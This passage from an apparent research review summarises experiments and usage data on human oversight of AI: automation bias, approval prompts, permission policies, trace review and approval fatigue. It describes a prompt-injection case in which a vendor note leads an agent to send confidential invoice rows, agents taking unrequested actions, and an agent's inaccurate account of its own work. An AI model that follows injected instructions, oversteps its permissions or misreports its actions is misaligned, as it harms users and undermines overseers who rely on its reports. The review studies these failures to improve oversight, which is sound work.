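Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while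 the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. For the conditions where the AI was wrong or deferred, the results were:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the model's wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so patients could be worse off despite the overall improvement from 50% to 55%. Similarly,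 if the agent normally displayed a fraud warning but left the field blank when its confidence was low, a clerk might take the blank to mean there was no fraud.

The experiment also gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the true diagnoses to find the wrong predictions and hid all of them, along with a few correct ones, whereas real software would miss some of the wrong ones. But clinicians who had used decision-support tools before recovered all of their lost accuracy when the software hid the wrong predictions, so practice may help. That comparison was exploratory, and these clinicians also differed from the others in other ways, such as age and training.

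Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied how to choose between people's answers and an AI model's without knowing which are right. More than 420 lay participants answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using people's answers where the model's confidence was low raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

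There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence also did little to identify these questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so showing that confidence to an overseer would not have helped either.

Xu and colleagues also gave people help with questions on which the model was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The help mostly led people to adopt correct answers, raising their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. It did little to help them override errors, as their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which was not significant.

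In another version, the model divided each question into parts and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with some long texts and factual questions but not with detecting deception. The model might divide a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody would be asked whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from this kind of work that selecting cases and designing assistance matter more than people's raw accuracy. That seems too optimistic about the participants in this experiment, who trailed the model by 19 points. But in one set of deceptive conversations, people were better at catching social manipulation and the model was better at catching technical threats, so assigning cases by type might work better than assigning them by confidence.

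### People and AI combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

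People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although statistical tests suggested that journals may have favoured studies with such gains. But the combination did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people chose from a set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this gain was not significant.

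The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

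A person working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone because people don't use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

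Most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier meta-analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison was possible for only 171 of the effect sizes. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain errors.

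The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. This doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors, because an explanation that persuades them to follow a mostly correct AI also raises their average score. The 2026 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. For both 2026 findings, the experiments being compared may have differed in other ways too.

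### Average accuracy and severe harm

Oversight is meant to reduce harm, but these averages mostly treat all errors alike. They therefore don't by themselves show that a company with an accurate AI system should remove the overseer.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and makes 20 mistakes. Of these, 18 cost €10 each, and two are frauds that cost €900 each. The agent's accuracy is 98%, and the shop loses €1,980. A clerk then reviews the requests. She stops both frauds, misses the 18 small mistakes, and wrongly changes 30 good refunds at a cost of €10 each. Her review reduces the loss to €480, but it would count as a failure in a meta-analysis because accuracy falls to 95.2%.

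Oversight could also raise accuracy while preventing little of the harm. A clerk who corrected ten of the small mistakes but missed both frauds would raise accuracy to 99% and save only €100. A change in average accuracy therefore does not show whether oversight prevents severe harm. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are.

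Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective. A person may take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so that the two together do better than either alone. If the two together do worse than the better one alone, that rules out only the third. An overseer who can take over when the refund agent breaks down is useful even if she would lower its accuracy when it is working normally.

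The averages are still a reason for concern about having a person review every output of an accurate system. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at an approval gate. If reviewers are no better at recognising severe errors than minor ones, they could cause more harm through unnecessary corrections than they prevent.

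### Where the recent experiments agree

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, wrong AI recommendations still misled people, including trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, included training in how to evaluate a language model's output. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who received AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received only correct advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the harm from errors in that advice, although the newsletter presents it as harm from using AI.

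The size of the problem varies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI improved performance overall, but it also found an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate counts only cases where participants changed their minds for the worse, errors they would probably not have made without the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more serious. The 7% is not directly comparable with the 12-point drop among the clinicians who treated respiratory failure, which is a difference in average accuracy.

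There is less agreement about remedies. Traffic-light indicators improved doctors' scores in one trial, and showing evidence without a verdict helped fact-checkers. Hiding wrong predictions reduced one kind of medical error but not another. None has enough support across different tasks for a designer to adopt it without testing it first.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of the tasks were short. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the clinicians in the selective prediction study needed about 20 minutes for nine cases. Experiments this short can't detect changes that may develop over months, such as a clerk who reviews refunds becoming bored and careless, or learning which mistakes the agent tends to make.

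Many participants were lay people paid to do online tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that such crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so their results may underestimate what professionals can do. Doctors assessing written cases are more realistic participants, but they know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake.

The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a company would tolerate in many deployed systems. It erred on a quarter of the meals, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the cases in the trials with erroneous ChatGPT advice. Researchers need many errors to get a usable result from a short session, but seeing an error every few minutes also gives people a reason to stay alert. A clerk whose agent is wrong once in 100 requests may go hours without seeing an error, and could easily catch a smaller share of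 errors than the participants in these experiments did.

Almost all the studies measured accuracy or a similar score, not harm. The study of respiratory failure came closer to measuring harm by separating missed treatments from unnecessary ones, but it did not estimate how much either would have hurt patients. A test of the refund clerk with planted errors should include both expensive and cheap ones, and count both the errors she stops and the money lost.

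## Experiments on people approving and reviewing AI agents' actions

An AI agent's action can be harder to judge than an AI recommendation. A person checking a recommendation can usually see all the relevant information, but whether an agent's email or payment is acceptable may depend on what the user asked for an hour earlier and on files the agent has opened since. Most experiments on how well people make these judgments date from 2026.

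### Approving a message

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), an earlier experiment, looked at a single step, sending a message. In it, 300 people in the United States wrote a reply or a post based on invented personal data. In one of the six scenarios, the participant's mother asked about work, and the data included confidential information about the employer. Participants then saw an agent's version and chose their own, the agent's or "both look good". The researchers did not mention privacy until after this choice, when they asked participants how harmful it would be to reveal each sensitive detail.

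On average, participants' own drafts revealed 15.7% of the details they rated as harmful. For the versions they chose, the figure was 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's draft, and 38.4% if it does not. Zhang and colleagues prefer the higher figure, because a user with no objection would let the agent send its message. Only 85 of the 300 participants were in a group that rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many others kept their own draft for reasons such as its tone, so they avoided the leak largely by chance.

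Participants had written their own version first, much as in the decide-first designs for AI advice. This should have made them more alert, so real users may do worse. But real users may also have advantages, because they can delete a sentence from the agent's draft, which participants could not do, and they have actual secrets to protect. The researchers picked agent messages that leaked all the sensitive details, so the experiment does not show how often agents leak them.

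### Deciding each time or in advance

A user whose agent takes dozens of actions a day may not want to read about each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling this problem, with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person used one to supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

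The three designs handled the lounge pass as follows:

- **Approval of each action:** the participant reads a description of the purchase and allows or denies it.
- **Automated review:** a language model compares the purchase with the user's task. It can let an action through or refer it to the participant, and it referred this one.
- **Permission policy:** before the day begins, the participant sets a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Under "allow" the agent buys the pass, under "never" the software blocks it, and under "ask" the participant gets a prompt.

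A rule against spending money would also block the airport ride. An automated reviewer can in principle tell the two purchases apart, because it takes the task into account.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Permission policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

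The policy group blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical correction, the difference from the group that approved each action was statistically significant, but the difference from the automated review group was not. Some participants in the policy group joined later and were not randomly assigned. Excluding them made both differences slightly larger.

Participants mostly used the rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent carried out, they had approved 133 at a prompt. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw at prompts, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since someone who banned access to private data never saw the prompts she would have refused. But the table counts those bans as blocks, so selection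 can't explain why the policy group blocked less overall. Yan could not establish the reason, but people who have written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk.

Participants may also have had good reasons to approve some of these actions. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which sounds helpful even though nobody had requested it. A better sign of poor oversight is that participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take.

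The experiment provides little evidence about how safe automated review is. Yan generated the model's decisions in advance, and the model happened to refer all seven unrequested actions to the participants. It therefore never made the most important mistake, approving a bad action. Automated review spared participants eight prompts for actions they had requested, but they showed no sign of judging the remaining prompts more carefully.

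A working permission policy could also perform worse than the one in this experiment, because software would have to sort the actions into categories. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. But people might be more willing to commit to narrower rules. A user who won't ban all spending may be willing to ban purchases above $20. The experiment offered only four broad categories, lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money.

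### When permitted steps add up to harm

Yan's participants could judge each action from its description. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is about cases where no single description reveals the problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the invoice rows that the user said must not leave the company.

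If an approval gate shows only the last step, the user cannot notice this. Previewing the plan would not help either, as with the malicious banner on the customer portal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later action.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. A separate program records which files and data the agent used to make each new file. When the agent wants to send report.csv, the screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

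The experiment compared this consequence view with three other interfaces, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one interface and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| Interface | What the person sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
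| Detailed prompt | Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, with the relevant ones connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence view and the log contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising those facts. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

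This uncertainty is unsurprising with only 20 people per interface, because a single participant who approved all six of her unsafe requests would add five percentage points to her group's rate. The effect on legitimate requests is just as unclear. People approved two fewer of them with the consequence view than with the log, and the data are compatible with a drop in the approval rate of up to about 11 percentage points. The consequence view may therefore make people somewhat more suspicious of all requests.

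It also did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases.

The statements on the screen were always correct in this experiment, whereas in a real product the recording program would have to find the violations. In a separate test without people, it detected 107 of 120 violations. Letting it block actions reduced one small agent's unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and the legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. The program was much less reliable when parts of the record were missing. If software can recognise a violation with confidence, there is little reason to ask a person to approve the action. Hossain and colleagues propose that the software handle the clear cases and send people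 those it cannot resolve.

### Reviewing finished work

Many users leave an agent alone and check its work when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this practice, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace of its actions with screenshots.

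In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once, including one to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants affected noticed. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

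The second study compared three summaries of the trace, which the researchers had prepared by hand. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible sequence of steps can still include one that the agent carried out badly.

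For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements into the trace. A tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, and links led to the evidence. The interface showed the agent's assumptions separately, such as that the user wanted the most common breed of dog. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the ordinary trace and half with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

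Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new interface.

When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the previous one, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was correct with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

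The participants could search the web and sometimes redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, since few people would make that effort at home. A real product would also need software to identify the agent's assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether automated monitors can do this.

Programmers can test an agent's code as well as read it, but they may trust the code too much when it passes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two others, and contained a defect that the checks did not detect in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects.

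Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result suggests that companies should choose overseers for their ability to do the task rather than their experience with agents.

### Checking while the agent works

By the time a user reviews the finished work, an early mistake may have spoiled every later step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model of when an agent should pause for a check. For each point at which it could pause next, the model adds up three expected costs:

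- the time the user needs to check the work so far
- the time to find and correct an error and redo the steps after it, weighted by how likely the first error is to fall on each step
- the time for the rest of the task

The model works backwards from the last step and selects the set of pauses with the lowest total. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time, so an early pause is often worthwhile.

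Forty-eight people tried this with simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds with the scheduled pauses and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but pauses made tasks with late errors 4.5% slower. Most participants (81%) preferred the pauses. The study mainly measured how long tasks took, not the share of errors that people missed. The model also assumes that users notice any error when they check.

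*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that lets users inspect and change each step. It reports that the 16 participants found errors that a review at the end would not have revealed. It concludes that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. A study of 16 people is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, although the conclusion fits the poor results of reviewing finished traces.

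In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents on websites with manipulative designs. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also increased their mental load and narrowed their attention. They could therefore miss problems elsewhere on the screen.

The evidence on approving plans is less encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead them to trust it appropriately. A plan can look sensible even if the agent will carry it out badly.

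### Patterns without a controlled test

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether a stop button, takeover control or undo function helps people limit the harm from an AI agent. The same is true of mode switchers, veto windows, watch mode, memory pages and sandbox indicators.

Some of the experiments included such controls without testing them. Magentic-UI's users could take over the browser in the first study, and the programmers could edit the agent's code, but the researchers did not compare them with people who lacked these options. Chen and colleagues point to benchmarks for how well agents handle interruptions, but these don't measure whether an overseer would interrupt in time.

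Engineers have tested some controls with simulated people. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a computer had assigned the approvals at random. This shows that the gate works as designed. The paper leaves the quality of human decisions to a later study.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and how well they recover. To test a refund agent's stop button, researchers could count the wrong payments sent before a clerk presses it and measure how much money the clerk gets back afterwards.

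### Speed, confidence and accuracy

A faster review can mean that the screen has made checking easier or that people are checking less. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the conventional prompt was fastest because there was little to read, and people approved more than half of the unsafe requests with it. The consequence view was faster than the log with no sign that people were less careful, probably because they had less searching to do. A company that measures only review time cannot tell these two cases apart.

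The programmers who missed a hidden defect spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, and those who caught it spent 10.8 minutes. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defect, so the difference isn't evidence that a slower review would have caught more defects.

Confidence was an even poorer guide. The programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect, and they were barely more confident when they caught one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness differed more, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are. In Yan's experiment, all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, although the policy group blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

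People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence view than with the log, so false confidence may not be inevitable. The consequence view drew on records from a separate program, whereas Magentic-UI's ticks showed the agent's own claims. This could explain why only Magentic-UI made people overconfident, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people working with compromised agents, attributes their failures to mistaken ideas about how agents work, so people who miss problems aren't necessarily careless.

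### Long tasks with rare errors

None of these experiments resembles a job in which an agent works for hours and seldom makes a serious mistake. Half of the requests in one experiment were malicious, and four of the six programming tasks contained defects. Yan's simulated day had only 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested.

The programming experiment offers weak evidence that people miss more defects when errors are less frequent. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If one correct task is enough to make people less careful, they may become much less careful after a long run of them.

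Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback. To give this kind of feedback in ordinary work, an organisation would have to plant some errors.

When unsafe requests are rare, preventing each additional harmful action also requires more wrong refusals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. With the log, they would on average approve 3.25 of the unsafe requests and refuse 124 legitimate ones. With the consequence view, they would approve 2.42 and refuse 140. Preventing one more harmful action would therefore mean about 20 more wrong refusals. This may be worthwhile for confidential files but not for €15 refunds. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe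 request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

More reliable agents would also change the case for scheduled pauses. Zhou and colleagues simulated agents that would complete only about a third of tasks without a mistake. For an agent that rarely fails, the model would schedule fewer pauses, and its assumption that the user notices every error at a pause would be harder to defend.

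## Studies of oversight in everyday work

Researchers who interview overseers or follow them at work can learn how overseers spend their time, what they skip and how they feel about the job. The researchers usually can't tell how many errors overseers miss, because nobody has planted errors to count. Most of these studies are about software developers, who were early users of AI agents, but one followed a group of university tutors for three months.

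### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents for work several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had wanted a broader group, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The other five developers described similar experiences, though Microsoft's habits may still have shaped the results.

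The developers described four forms of oversight:

- **Control set beforehand:** the developer configures the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it must never delete or by writing standing instructions about the project.
- **Joint planning:** the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer splits the work into small pieces. One developer sometimes wrote the core of the code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point.
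- **Real-time monitoring:** the developer watches the agent's log or stated reasoning and steps in if something goes wrong.
- **Later review:** the developer checks the finished code and corrects it or sends it back.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work, so this division by time partly reflects their questions.

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and an agent often finished before there was much to watch. Developers who noticed trouble tended to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that an agent did not recover when corrected midway, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

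Developers had difficulty with each form of oversight. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did, however they configured it, and some had never changed the default settings. When planning, developers found it hard to know how much detail to specify. One gave the example of asking for a program for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The developer said an agent would write code for exactly that stop, whereas an experienced programmer would realise that the program also needs the length of the stop.

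When developers reviewed code later, their main difficulty was that they had not written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Asking an agent to fix an error also created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code too, and the developer then had to review everything again.

How carefully developers reviewed code depended on its purpose. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read every line, because colleagues relied on his understanding of the code when they made decisions. Another let the agent work freely on prototypes for demonstrations. This seems sensible, since an error in a prototype does little harm.

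### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use to get through later review:

- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

The experiments on reviewing agents' work raise concerns about the first two, since people accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable and missed most hidden defects in code that had passed its tests. Several interviewed developers recognised that tests are only as good as the people who write or check them. One imagined a future in which people review only the tests and not the code. That could work for some software, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding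 into each.

The fourth shortcut is harder to avoid. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is useful only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. They don't claim that every shortcut is safe, and interviews can't show how many defects each one lets through. People may also describe their own work inaccurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how developers said they would review code and how they did.

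Surveys suggest that quick approvals are common outside this small group. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Their overall code-review habits did not predict whether they did so. People who checked code for unusual cases were somewhat less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but people who consulted documentation were somewhat more likely to let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its most careful code reviewers will also be careful with approval prompts.

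Few developers seem to want more prompts. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review.

### Approvals and interruptions in usage data

Companies that sell agents can count what users do instead of asking them. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover Claude Code. Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from Anthropic itself, and the company has used some of them to argue for its own automated reviewer.

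Users accepted 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's August 2026 figure, and 93% according to an earlier post by the company. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users seem to look harder at plans than at single commands, which Anthropic treats as evidence that they approve commands out of habit. This is suggestive, but users may reject more plans because a plan contains many choices to disagree with, while a command that runs some tests gives them little to object to. They may also reject a plan just to get a better version.

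Users' settings are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python script, which can do almost anything a shell command can. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Approval gates don't protect users who have switched them off, but the figures don't show why users did so, and some may have been working on isolated machines where the risk was small.

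Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents and models. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeded 40% among people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions, while interruptions by users rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns.

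Experienced users may therefore be shifting from being in the loop to being on the loop. Someone who no longer sees approval prompts can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Experienced users are also self-selected, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides evidence from outside the company. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote it together. But code written entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for people working alone. People may give agents different kinds of projects, which could explain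 part of the gap. Still, how often users push back is a poor measure of how safe the code is.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

To detect approval fatigue, researchers need requests that people should refuse, and they need to present them at different points in a session.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers believed they were taking part in a general coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

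The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Fatigue would also explain only part of the poor result, since about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own files.

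Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different kinds of work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

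### What overseers want from an interface

Oversight can fail over time because of fatigue, and boredom or a sense of pointlessness may also contribute. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied how the work feels to the people who do it. They held four workshops, each with three people with experience grading in computer science or psychology. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants then discussed what had helped or frustrated them, and in a second session built paper models of a better interface.

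Most graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this slow and frustrating, because the AI saved them no work. They then discussed checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those of students who had narrowly failed. Some also suggested picking answers that were easy or fun to check, though this might not reveal the AI's mistakes.

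Four requirements came out of the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their own role, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes good work as stimulating, offering mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. The result is a list of twelve considerations for designers:

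| Quality of the work | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to failing |
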